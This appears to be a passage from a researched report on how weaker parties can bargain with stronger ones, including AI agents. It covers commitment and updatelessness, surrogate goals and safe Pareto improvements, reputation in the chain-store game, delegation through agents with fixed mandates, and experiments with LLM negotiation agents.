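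They also consider a researcher who copied the system's code before it could change itself. A system that follows causal decision theory treats the copy's behavior as beyond its control, so it sees no benefit in binding itself to refuse. If it is certain that the copy would pay, it might even pay up to $49 million to avoid being changed into a system that refuses. An updateless system that also recognizes that it and its copy must decide alike would refuse, and the researcher would foresee this. But Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory general account of which decisions are tied together in this way.

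Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once. The quality of those commitments depends on the beliefs the agent starts with. An agent that starts out convinced that others will give in will bully them, while one convinced that they have already committed will yield.

DiGiovanni grants that an updateless agent can use later reflection to avoid careless commitments, such as one that overlooks another reasonable standard of fairness. But two updateless agents will each refuse to let their choice depend on the other's demands. They are then back in Chicken, choosing simultaneously, with no guarantee that they start with the same beliefs. They can crash, like the drivers who each thought the other 60% likely to yield.

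A weaker party using this defense has to work out a good policy early, stick to it even when it hurts, and convince the other side that it will stick to it. People find all three hard. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and later said he was glad that he couldn't really commit to it.

### Delayed and conditional commitments

A delay can give both sides time to notice a clash. Under one proposed protocol, every commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, say a minute, and its maker can withdraw it until then. Alice commits to go straight, and a second later Bob, who hasn't seen this, does the same. Because Bob committed second, he may make his final decision depend on hers, and he chooses to withdraw if she doesn't. She stays committed, so he yields and they don't crash. Both submit their final decisions in encrypted form so that neither can pressure the other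 by revealing a decision early.

The protocol needs a shared system that records who committed first, and it fails if people can bind themselves just as credibly outside it. People would also still race to commit first, because whoever does gets the better outcome. A person facing a fast AI system would probably be second every time. The delay would prevent a crash, but she would still have to yield.

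Conditional commitments work best when both sides want the same outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can be written to cooperate only if the other program's code is identical to its own, which makes mutual cooperation safe. Each side must be able to show its code and read the other's. But in Chicken, the two sides disagree about who should yield, and matching code does not resolve this.

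### Threats against something harmless

A surrogate goal leaves the bargain unchanged but removes the damage when bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI bargaining agent to mind Alice burning $100 exactly as much as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to her.

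Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 and his agent gives in to 70% of such threats. Without the surrogate goal, Alice runs the advertisements in the other 30% of cases, which costs Bob an average of $300 per threat. With the surrogate goal, she carries out those threats by burning her own money, which costs Bob nothing. He still has to leave the market 70% of the time, so the surrogate goal protects him only when bargaining fails.

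The agent has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it gives in less often when Alice threatens to burn money, she will go back to threats involving advertisements, and if it gives in more often, Bob loses more than before. Even when the agent responds to both equally, Alice has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, though this could hurt Bob if Alice fails to notice the surrogate goal.

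They tested language models on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked much less well than two other methods:

- Fine-tuning trained a model, GPT-3.5, to answer the harmless threat as it would have answered the ordinary one.
- A three-step procedure had a model detect the harmless threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and then answer the translation in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals.

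The fresh context matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. The two methods matched the desired responses about equally well, but the three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

A weaker party needs a delegate for this, since few people could make themselves dread someone else's money being burned. The other side must also believe that the delegate really has this goal. A capability gap may help here, because a counterpart that predicts the delegate accurately can see for itself how the delegate would respond.

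### A safer version of the same game

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to a bargain that leaves no side worse off, however the sides would have played the original. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how two players can find such a change without agreeing on who would have won the original.

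One example is a version of Chicken in which the second player has an extra option, called Concede, that gives the first player 8 and her 0. She would never choose it, because yielding is always better for her, but it produces the largest combined payoff. Before playing, both players commit to playing a substitute game with tokens and letting its result determine their real actions and a payment between them.

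| Choices (first player, second player) | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens | How they produce the new payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both yield |
| Straight, yield | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | She concedes and he pays her 3 |
| Yield, straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | She concedes and he pays her 5 |
| Yield, yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | She concedes and he pays her 4 |

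Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves every comparison that matters to the players, so they have no reason to play differently. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each player goes straight one time in six in both versions. The average payoff, however, rises from about 2.67 to 3.83.

The players can't just agree on 4 each, because a player who thinks he would win the original game expects 5. With tokens, he still gets 5 if he is right. If both players are overconfident and go straight, they each get −2 instead of −9. The agreement has to keep a real chance of a crash, or going straight would become too attractive.

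A weaker player who always yields gets 3 instead of 1, but she still yields. She has to know the payoffs, be able to bind herself jointly with the other side, and trust that he will pay. She may not need to find the safe Pareto improvement herself, because she can check a proposed table like this one entry by entry. Finding one can be much harder. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proves that in some settings even deciding whether one exists is computationally hard.

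The stronger side also has to take part. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems or their overseers might first lock in commitments that rule such agreements out or weaken the other side's reasons to accept them. A player who knows a crash will do less harm may be tempted to demand more, and a counterpart who expects this may prefer to keep the original, more dangerous game.

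## Can a weak player build a reputation for toughness if opponents can see what it really is?

A bargainer who cannot bind herself may still seem tough if she acts tough where later opponents can see it. This works only if they have some doubt about her type, meaning her true preferences or constraints. If she will face many opponents, a tiny doubt can be enough, and even an accurate test of her type may leave that much. But in a series of encounters with a known end, she can't deter anyone once everyone is certain that she is soft and knows that everyone else is certain too.

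### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten posed the problem in 1978. Suppose a woman owns shops in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If he does, she can share the market with him or start a price war. Each rival knows how she treated the earlier ones.

| | Rival's payoff | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival opens, owner shares | 0.5 | 0 |
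| Rival opens, owner fights | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last town the owner has no later rivals to deter, so she will share, and the rival opens. The rival in the 19th town knows that the last rival will open whatever happens, so a price war now would gain the owner nothing. He opens too. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, so all 20 rivals open and she earns nothing.

Selten called this a paradox because it seems obvious that a few early price wars would frighten the other rivals. In his lecture notes *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, the economist Alexander Wolitzky (2024) imagines 1,000 rivals, of whom the first 100 have all opened and met a price war. Under the theory, the 101st should still expect no fight, even though that prediction was wrong for each of the first 100.

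### How a slight doubt deters

Two papers published together in 1982 resolved the paradox. In one of them, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), the rivals think there is a small chance that the owner is tough. A tough owner gets 0 from fighting and −1 from sharing, so she always fights. A soft owner has the payoffs in the table, but she can imitate a tough one. If she ever shares, she reveals that she is soft, and every later rival opens.

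A rival who opens gets 0.5 minus the probability of a price war, so he stays out if he thinks a price war is more than 50% likely. In the last town only a tough owner would fight, so the last rival stays out if he thinks the owner is more than 50% likely to be tough.

With two towns left, suppose the rivals think she is 30% likely to be tough. If a soft owner always fought in the first town, the last rival would learn nothing from a price war. He would still put the chance at 30% and open, so she would have gained nothing by fighting. If a soft owner never fought there, the last rival would conclude from a price war that she was tough and stay out, so a soft owner would want to fight. In equilibrium she therefore fights some of the time, just often enough that a price war raises the last rival's estimate to 50%. This makes the overall chance of a price war 30/50, or 60%, which is enough to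 keep the current rival out as well. He would stay out whenever he thought she was more than 25% likely to be tough.

Each extra town halves the required estimate again. In general, a rival gains b if the owner shares and b − 1 if she fights. With n encounters left, including his own, he stays out if he thinks the chance that she is tough is above bⁿ.

| Encounters left | Rival stays out if the chance of toughness is above |
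|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 6.25% |
| 6 | 1.6% |
| 7 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 14 | 0.006% |

A 1% chance that the owner is tough therefore keeps rivals out as long as at least seven encounters remain. With 20 towns, the first 14 rivals stay out, so a soft owner earns 28 instead of nothing without having to fight any of them. She earns nothing on average from the last six towns.

In Milgrom and Roberts (1982), *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, the owner certainly loses money by fighting, but rivals allow for a small chance that she follows a simple rule of always fighting. Some rivals open anyway because they have little to gain elsewhere. In one example, each rival could earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as by sharing the market. If the chance that the owner follows the rule is about one in a thousand, at most four rivals will open against an owner who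 always fights, however long the series. If the chance is one in a billion, at most 14 will.

### How much a test takes away

Suppose all the rivals think the owner is 1% likely to be tough. They then watch her take a test that correctly identifies 99% of tough owners and 99% of soft ones, and the result is "soft". Among 10,000 such owners, 100 would be tough and 9,900 soft. The result would be "soft" for one of the tough owners and 9,801 of the soft ones, so the chance that she is tough is now one in 9,802, or about 0.01%.

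That is still enough to keep rivals out when at least 14 encounters remain. In the 20 towns, she now deters seven rivals instead of 14, and her earnings fall from 28 to 14. With 13 towns or fewer, she would earn nothing.

Greater accuracy raises the number of encounters she needs, but slowly.

| Accuracy of the test | Chance of toughness after it reads "soft" | Encounters needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
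| No test | 1% | 7 |
| 99% | about 0.01% | 14 |
| 99.9% | about 0.001% | 17 |
| 99.9999% | about 0.000001% | 27 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

Perfect identification is therefore different in kind from a very good test. With no doubt left, Selten's reasoning applies again and every rival opens.

### When rivals know but are not sure that others know

The test has this effect because everyone sees its result together, which makes the result common knowledge. Each rival knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that they know he knows it, and so on, and the owner knows all this too. If a rival tests her in private, she may still be able to deter him.

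Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two rivals and three equally likely situations:

- The owner is tough, and only the first rival can be sure of it.
- The owner is soft, and only the first rival knows it.
- The owner is soft, and both rivals know it.

A soft owner can't tell which of the last two situations she is in. A price war costs her 0.2, and having a town to herself is worth 1 more than sharing it. Each rival gets 1 if he opens and she shares the town, 0 if he opens and she fights, and 0.8 if he stays out.

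Suppose the first rival opens. If she shares, the second rival learns she is soft and opens too. If she fights, a second rival who doesn't know her type still thinks she is 50% likely to be tough. Opening would give him 0.5 on average, so he stays out. A price war therefore has an even chance of keeping the second town for her, which makes it worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to her on average. She will fight, so the first rival stays out even though he knows she is soft.

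This holds even in the third situation, where both rivals know she is weak. She fights because she isn't sure that the second rival knows. Kreps and Wilson consider common knowledge of weakness a very strong assumption in real life, and think that relaxing it only slightly can restore the reputation effect.

### What a patient player can count on

The chain-store result depends on which kind of tough player opponents think the owner might be. A small chance that she is committed to always sharing would not help her. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found that a sufficiently patient player gets almost as much in every equilibrium as if she were committed to the action she would most like to bind herself to. This holds as long as opponents give some positive probability to her being committed to that action.

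Kovařík and colleagues' Commitment Game can illustrate the argument. The column player wants to be bound to R, which would give her 2. The row player plays U if he thinks R is more than two-thirds likely. Otherwise he may play D, which leaves her with 0. Suppose she meets a long line of row players, each of whom plays once and knows all her past moves. At first they think there is a 1% chance that she is bound to R.

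If she chooses R every time, then whenever a row player thought R was at most two-thirds likely, seeing it makes the estimated probability that she is bound at least 1.5 times as high. This can happen at most 11 times, because a twelfth would push the estimate above 100%. She gets 2 in every other round. If a public test had first lowered the estimate to 0.01%, she might have 22 bad rounds instead of 11, which hardly matters over thousands of rounds.

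As Wolitzky points out, the row players only have to expect her to choose R, even if they don't conclude that she is bound to it.

Levine and Fudenberg note that the result needs adjusting when players don't move simultaneously. In the chain-store game, a rival who stays out never sees whether the owner would have fought him, so she may have no chance to show that she is tough.

The guarantee can also fail against a single opponent who is as patient as she is. He may suspect that she will choose R only until he adapts to it, and will then punish him. Her past moves can't disprove this, because he has never adapted. Wolitzky describes a result by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas in which two equally patient players can do badly even when both want the same outcome and each might be committed to it.

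### Reputations that fade

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies what happens when opponents see only noisy signals of a player's actions. In an example with the same structure as theirs, a workshop owner can work carefully or carelessly, and each customer can order the expensive product or the basic one. Customers see only whether earlier products turned out well, which is more likely, but not certain, if she was careful.

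| Owner's payoff | Customer orders expensive | Customer orders basic |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful work** | 2 | 0 |
| **Careless work** | 3 | 1 |

The customer prefers the expensive product only if the owner is likely enough to work carefully. If customers think the owner might be someone who always works carefully, a patient owner can build a good reputation and earn an average payoff of almost 2.

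Once customers are confident in her, however, one bad product hardly changes their minds, so she can occasionally be careless at almost no risk. But the bad products accumulate, and customers eventually learn that she is an ordinary owner. Cripps and colleagues prove that this happens in every equilibrium, unless the behavior she is known for is what she would choose anyway.

This is compatible with the patient player's guarantee, which concerns her average payoff as seen from the start. A reputation can last long enough to be very profitable before it disappears.

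If customers could see exactly how she worked, the threat of being exposed by a single lapse could keep her careful forever. Seeing her type would have the opposite effect, because they would know from the start that she is only imitating a careful person.

Wolitzky describes two ways reputations can last despite the noise. The player's type can change occasionally, so that customers never become certain of it, or customers can have short memories. In one model with short memories, the player exploits customers whenever her visible record is clean, then slowly wins back their trust.

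### When both sides imitate stubborn people

The owner's rivals have no reputation of their own to protect. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), two people must divide a sum, and each might be a stubborn type who never accepts less than a fixed share. Ordinary bargainers imitate these types, and each waits for the other to give in.

Suppose they are dividing $100, each demands $60, and each day of delay reduces the value of a deal to each of them by about 1%. There is a 10% chance that he is truly stubborn and a 1% chance that she is. In equilibrium, she gives in at once 90% of the time. If she doesn't, the chance that she is stubborn rises to 10%, the same as his, and a standoff begins. Either may give in at any point over the next 115 days or so, and anyone still holding out after that is truly stubborn.

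An ordinary bargainer in his position gets $58 on average, and one in hers gets $40. If each had started with a 10% chance of being stubborn, neither would have given in at once, and each would have averaged only $40. Delay and the risk of a permanent standoff would have used up the other $20.

Testing a player's type does more damage here than in the chain-store game, because the outcome depends on how the two players' reputations compare. Suppose he takes a public test that is 99% accurate and the result is "soft". The chance that he is stubborn falls from 10% to about 0.11%, well below her 1%. Now he is the one who gives in at once, about 89% of the time, even though she has done nothing to seem tougher.

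A bargainer is stronger in this contest if they have a higher chance of being truly stubborn, make a more modest demand, or face an opponent who finds waiting harder. As both bargainers' chances of being stubborn shrink toward zero, patience comes to determine the division. If they can choose from a wide enough range of demands to imitate, a bargainer who loses 1% a day by waiting gets about two-thirds against one who loses 2%.

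### When the tough players chose to be tough

Milgrom and Roberts suggested that rivals might suspect an owner of toughness for one reason in particular, that she may have committed herself to fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, examined whether an owner who could make this commitment would want to. In their model, the owner has a small chance of being able to bind herself in advance to a complete plan for all the towns. The rivals receive a report of her plan that is almost always right. In the only equilibrium outcome, every rival opens and the owner never fights.

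Suppose a bound owner's plan includes some price wars, and consider the last town where she would fight. Nobody fights after that, so all later rivals open, and a soft owner has no reason to fight in this town either. In earlier towns, a soft owner copies the bound owner, so the rival in this town can't tell from an owner's record which type she is. He still thinks she is probably soft, so he opens. The bound owner then fights a price war that deters nobody, and she would have done better with a plan to share there. Any plan that includes price wars has a last one, so this argument rules out all such plans.

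The report doesn't help her because the rivals dismiss any unexpected report as an error, as in Bagwell's argument about a single noisy commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude commitments to randomized plans. Allowing them might restore the value of commitment here too.

A soft player's imitation of toughness may therefore work only if some people are tough by nature. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a tough owner fights because she prefers to, whether or not it deters anyone, and this is why a soft owner can deter others by imitating her.

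### The chain-store game in the laboratory

In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had people play the chain-store game at Princeton University. A defender faced either four or eight challengers in turn, and had a one-third chance of being the tough type. A soft defender who was challenged got 160 points for backing down and 70 for fighting. If the challenger stayed out, the defender got 300.

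In a follow-up with only one encounter, soft defenders fought just 8% of the time. They fought much more often in the longer games, which suggests that they were trying to build a reputation. This also worked, because challengers were less likely to enter against a defender who had never backed down than against one who had.

The timing didn't fit the theory. In games with four challengers, about 36% of first challengers should have entered, but over 80% did. In games with eight, none of the first three should have entered, but most first challengers did. Most soft defenders gave in to the first challenger, then fought in the middle of the game, and kept fighting near the end, when it no longer benefited them.

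Soft defenders were also 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first challenger when they faced eight challengers than when they faced four, although the longer game should have given them more reason to fight. Practice helped only partly, since those facing eight still backed down against the first about half the time after several rounds of the whole game. One player advised, "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time."

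An earlier experiment suggests that people come to the laboratory already unsure whether their opponents are all soft. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, ran games with eight challengers, some with tough defenders created by the experimenters and some without. Soft defenders often fought early challengers in both kinds of game. Fighting would have been pointless if everyone had been sure that there were no tough players. Players may have suspected that some people enjoy a fight, and a few of Tingley and Walter's subjects did seem to dislike looking weak.

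Deterrence often fails, though. In the experiments in the dissertation *An experimental investigation of market entry problems*, challengers entered in 459 of 550 trials (83%), and defenders who tried to deter them mostly failed. The dissertation suggests that more challengers or larger payoffs might have helped. In bargaining, by contrast, *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) found broad support for Abreu and Gul's theory, because subjects imitated the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced.

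### What a visibly soft player can still do

A player who can't hide her type can try to change it. The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason* that emotions do this for people. Someone who gets angry enough will fight over an injury even when she would lose more by fighting than she could recover. If others can see this about her, they leave her alone. Frank thought such emotions deter because their outward signs are hard to fake.

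People seem to read each other only moderately well. In an experiment Frank published with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993, strangers talked for half an hour before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma once, and they predicted each other's choices better than chance. But when Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed research on lie detection in 2006, they found that people distinguished lies from truths only 54% of the time on average.

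If toughness is about as hard to read as honesty, people can imitate it fairly safely. A "soft" result from a public test with 54% accuracy would lower a 1% chance of toughness only to about 0.85%, and the shop owner would still deter rivals with seven encounters left, as before. An observer who is right 99% of the time removes most of a soft owner's protection but makes real toughness more valuable. If that observer judges the owner to be tough, the chance of toughness rises from 1% to 50%, which deters everyone except possibly the last rival.

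Real toughness costs money when someone challenges it anyway. Suppose some rivals would profit from opening a shop even during a price war. In the 20 towns, a visibly tough owner earns 2 for each rival she deters and loses 1 for each rival she fights. She makes more money than a visibly soft owner as long as fewer than two-thirds of the rivals would profit despite a price war.

A binding rule can make a weak player fight without changing her temperament. If the owner signs a contract to forfeit 1.5 to a third party whenever she shares a market, sharing gives her −1.5 and fighting gives her −1. She will then fight even in the last town, and a rival who can see both her preferences and her contract stays out. A company can get a similar effect by hiring managers whose pay depends on fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter warn that the parties can often renegotiate such incentive contracts, so rivals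 may doubt that the contracts will hold.

A soft player can also build a reputation for toughness with people who know less about her than her counterpart does. In Milgrom and Roberts's example, the first rival knows that the owner is soft but stays out because she would fight a price war to convince the second rival that she is tough. This works only if the second rival will see what she does, and if the chance of deterring him is worth more to her than the price war costs. The first rival could remove her reason to fight by publicly proving that she is soft.

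Finally, Selten's argument depends on there being a last town. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the series never ends and the owner cares enough about the future, she can deter every rival even when everyone knows she is soft. Rivals stay out until she shares a market, and after that they all open. With the payoffs used here, fighting is worthwhile if each encounter has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another, because losing her record would lower her payoff by 2 in each later town. But in another equilibrium, she always shares and every rival opens. Since the same soft owner could be in either equilibrium, even a rival who knows her preferences perfectly has to work out which one she expects.

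## Does it help to bargain through an agent with fixed instructions?

A bargainer who would give way under pressure can send a delegate who won't. The delegate works within a mandate, which is the set of instructions and limits given by the person he represents, the principal. This helps if the other side can see the mandate and the principal can't change it before the talks end. If either condition fails, the delegate usually adds little and can do harm. With an AI agent, the other side usually can't see the prompt that instructs it, and the principal can usually change that prompt during the talks.

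### Two ways a delegate can stand firm

In Schelling's account, a delegate can be firm because nobody can change his instructions in time. For example, a buyer whose employer won't let him pay more than $16,000 is stuck with that limit if only the company's directors can change it and they won't be able to meet for several months. A messenger with a final offer is in the same position if the deadline will pass before he can go home for new orders. American negotiators are firmer abroad when a law limits what they may concede and Congress won't reconvene in time to change it.

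Negotiators sometimes limit their own authority on purpose. Before wage talks, union leaders who want $2 an hour may stir up their members and even persuade them that any negotiator who accepts much less is incompetent. The leaders then can't accept $1.60 without risking their positions. Management faces a strike that the leaders have made likely and can no longer prevent.

A delegate can also be firm because his own interests differ from his principal's. Schelling's example is car insurance. Suppose a driver is owed $3,000 after an accident, and suing would cost $5,000. On his own he would drop the claim, and the other driver knows it. His insurance company may sue anyway, because it has many other claims to settle and a reputation for backing down would hurt it in those.

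### A delegate who needs 60

Suppose a proposer offers a responder part of 100, and the responder can accept or leave both with nothing. If the responder cares only about his own payoff, he will accept 1, so the proposer offers 1.

Now he sends a delegate, whom he pays as follows:

- 5 for a deal that gives the responder at least 60
- 1 for coming home without a deal
- nothing for a deal below 60

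The delegate earns more by refusing an offer of 59 than by accepting it. If the proposer knows these terms, she offers 60 and keeps 40, because any lower offer would leave her with nothing. The responder pays the delegate 5 and keeps 55.

The proposer gives way only if 40 is better than her alternatives. If she could get 45 from someone else, the talks fail and the responder has paid 1 for nothing. She must also believe that the delegate is bound by his instructions and not secretly free to accept anything. Offering 1 would earn her 99 if he is free and nothing if he is bound, while offering 60 would earn her 40 either way. Offering 60 is therefore better only if she thinks he is more than about 60% likely to be bound. If the delegate held out for 80, she would need to be about 80% sure.

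The responder and his delegate may also want to change the terms. If the proposer offers 30, the delegate should refuse, and the responder then loses 1. Both would rather agree on a new fee of 2 for accepting, which gives the responder 28 and the delegate 2 instead of 1. If the proposer expects them to do this, she has no reason to offer 60.

*Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* derives a similar contract for a seller who hires an intermediary. If the contract can commit her, she gains substantially by setting a minimum price and paying the intermediary a commission only above it. If it can't, she does best with a simple linear contract.

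### Visible and secret contracts

In 1991 Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed that even two rivals who would otherwise hurt each other can reach outcomes as good as full cooperation by acting through delegates, if everyone can see the delegates' contracts and nobody can renegotiate them. But if two competing firms each use visible contracts to give their managers a reason to produce more, both can earn lower profits than if the owners had decided for themselves.

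Michael Katz argued in the same year that a secret contract cannot serve as a commitment. A responder whose agent has secret instructions to demand 60 gets no better offer and loses every lower one. Poulsen and Roos's second movers had the same problem when they secretly refused to look at a demand. Fershtman and Kalai later worked out conditions under which even secret delegation can affect an ultimatum bargain.

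Laboratory markets show that secrecy can weaken a commitment. Martin, Normann and Snyder had a monopoly supplier sell to two competing firms. The market regularly reached the monopoly outcome when the supplier's contracts were public, but rarely when they were secret. Under secret contracts, total profits averaged only two-thirds of the maximum.

### What happened when people sent delegates

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested delegation in an ultimatum game. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether they had to use one or chose to. The delegate didn't commit the proposer to anything, so responders must have been reacting to something else about the delegate. They may have blamed the proposer less for a low offer, as Conrads and Irlenbusch's responders did when a proposer didn't know how much the offer would give the responder.

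Responders who sent a delegate whose contract the proposer couldn't see got a smaller share than responders who bargained for themselves. Katz had predicted that a secret contract would make no difference. Proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. People often turn down an insulting offer even though it costs them money, and the risk of rejection discourages proposers from making one. A responder who sends someone less easily insulted loses that protection.

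Delegates can also make deals harder to reach. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, found substantially more inefficiency when agents bargained than when their principals did. They offer this as a reason face-to-face bargaining works so well in laboratories but seems to break down often elsewhere, where agents do much of the bargaining.

If using a delegate can improve a bargainer's position, bargainers have a reason to pretend they used one. In the experiment in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could let a third person divide the money, or divide it themselves and blame that person. The responder couldn't check who had decided. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it.

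### Negotiating with a parliament at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam applied this reasoning to diplomacy in 1988. In his account, a leader plays two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who must approve the result. Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that would win approval at home.

Suppose two countries are negotiating a tariff. The importing country wants a high tariff, and its parliament will approve anything from 8% up. The exporting country wants a low one, and its parliament will approve anything up to 12%. A deal can fall anywhere between 8% and 12%. If the exporter's parliament would accept at most 9%, any deal would set the tariff between 8% and 9%. If it would accept at most 7%, no deal would be possible.

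A leader may also sign an agreement in good faith and then lose the vote at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. A foreign government that fears this has less reason to make concessions, because it may give something up and get nothing back.

*Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a 1993 collection of case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, tested these ideas on real negotiations. Leaders seldom tied their own hands deliberately, and the tactic seldom won them much. A few case studies can't show how much a constraint helps when the leader did not create it, but they are evidence against the idea that a leader can easily create one.

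*Bargaining on Behalf of a Constituency* (2009) models a group that elects someone to bargain for it, as union members do. Even if the two negotiators hide nothing from each other, conflicts between what the representative wants and what the group wants can be enough to make the bargaining severely inefficient.

### Patience written into a prompt

Companies now use AI agents for some of their bargaining. Walmart, for example, uses agents from Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied how such agents carry out their instructions, using 9,840 negotiations between language models.

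In the game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, while the seller thinks each is equally likely. The nine models that took part were a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

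In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. They took about three rounds on average, although perfectly rational players would have needed 1.25.

| Model tier | Possible gains captured | Average rounds | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
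| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

Fixed instructions are of little use if the agent can't work out when they apply. Every agent had instructions to refuse a contract that would lose money, but the baseline models signed such contracts in almost a fifth of their negotiations. Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20%), signed nearly all of them. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

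How the gains were split depended heavily on which company made the model. When models played copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The companies' flagship models then played one another.

| Model | Buyer's share against a copy of itself | Its share as buyer against the other two | Its share as seller against the other two |
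|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max's high score as a buyer in the first column is due only to its buying from another Qwen3-Max, which is a weak seller. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller. GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35% when it bought from GPT-5.2.

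Each prompt also gave the agent a patience figure. An agent with 0.9 had to treat a deal as losing 10% of its value with each round of delay, and an agent with 0.4 had to treat it as losing 60%. Buyers averaged 71% of the gains when they had 0.9 and the seller had 0.4, and 40% when the figures were reversed. In theory, these shares should have been 91% and 13%, so they shifted in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an even split.

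Liang and Xu compared the effect of patience on shares with the effects of the model's tier, the buyer's demand and who made the first offer. Together, the four features explained only 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. The comparison left out the model's provider.

A principal can write any cost of delay into the delegate's prompt, whatever the real cost is. The delegate then has different interests from the principal's, as the insurance company does in Schelling's example. When delay really cost a seller 30% a round, seven of the nine models earned the seller more with a prompt that put the loss at 10% than with one that gave the true figure.

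But exaggerating patience doesn't always help. When delay actually cost 10% a round, no seller model gained on average from being given a figure other than the true one, and five of the nine buyer models did better when the prompt made them less patient than their principal. GPT-5-mini, for example, earned its buyer 234 more with a figure of 0.7 than with the true 0.9. Liang and Xu identified the best figures after seeing the results, so a company that has to choose in advance should expect to gain less.

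In all these negotiations, both agents knew both patience figures. Each prompt stated the other side's figure as a fact, so the agents had no reason to suspect a bluff. A company that invented a figure for a real negotiation would have to make the other side believe it.

### The people who write the prompts

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 for it as a trade-in, and the buyer could get a similar car from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test them in as many simulated negotiations as they liked. The better their agents did, the larger the bonus they earned.

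*Agentic Interactions* found that prices negotiated by agents built on the same model varied at least as much as prices people negotiated directly. The agents' prices depended on who had written their prompts, although the agents knew nothing about the writers. The writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, while the content of the prompts explained about 63%. Using better models made little difference.

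Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". A less capable bargainer who uses an AI agent may still be at a disadvantage, because the outcome then depends on skill at writing instructions rather than haggling.

The experiment doesn't show whether a strict price limit would have helped. According to notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, strict minimum or maximum prices were one feature of bad prompts, while the recommended prompts gave the agent a rich set of instructions. This advice makes sense if the other side can't see the prompt, because a secret limit can rule out deals without winning any concessions.

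Prompts also mattered in a much larger competition, which Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues ran and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Entrants repeatedly revised the prompts of their negotiating agents, which played about 120,000 negotiations, a count that later grew to 182,812, with 286 people writing prompts. Vaccaro and her colleagues found that agents' warmth affected the results. Liang and Xu found that the differences between providers persisted even when agents could exchange only numbers, so style is only part of the explanation.

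### Taking advice or handing over control

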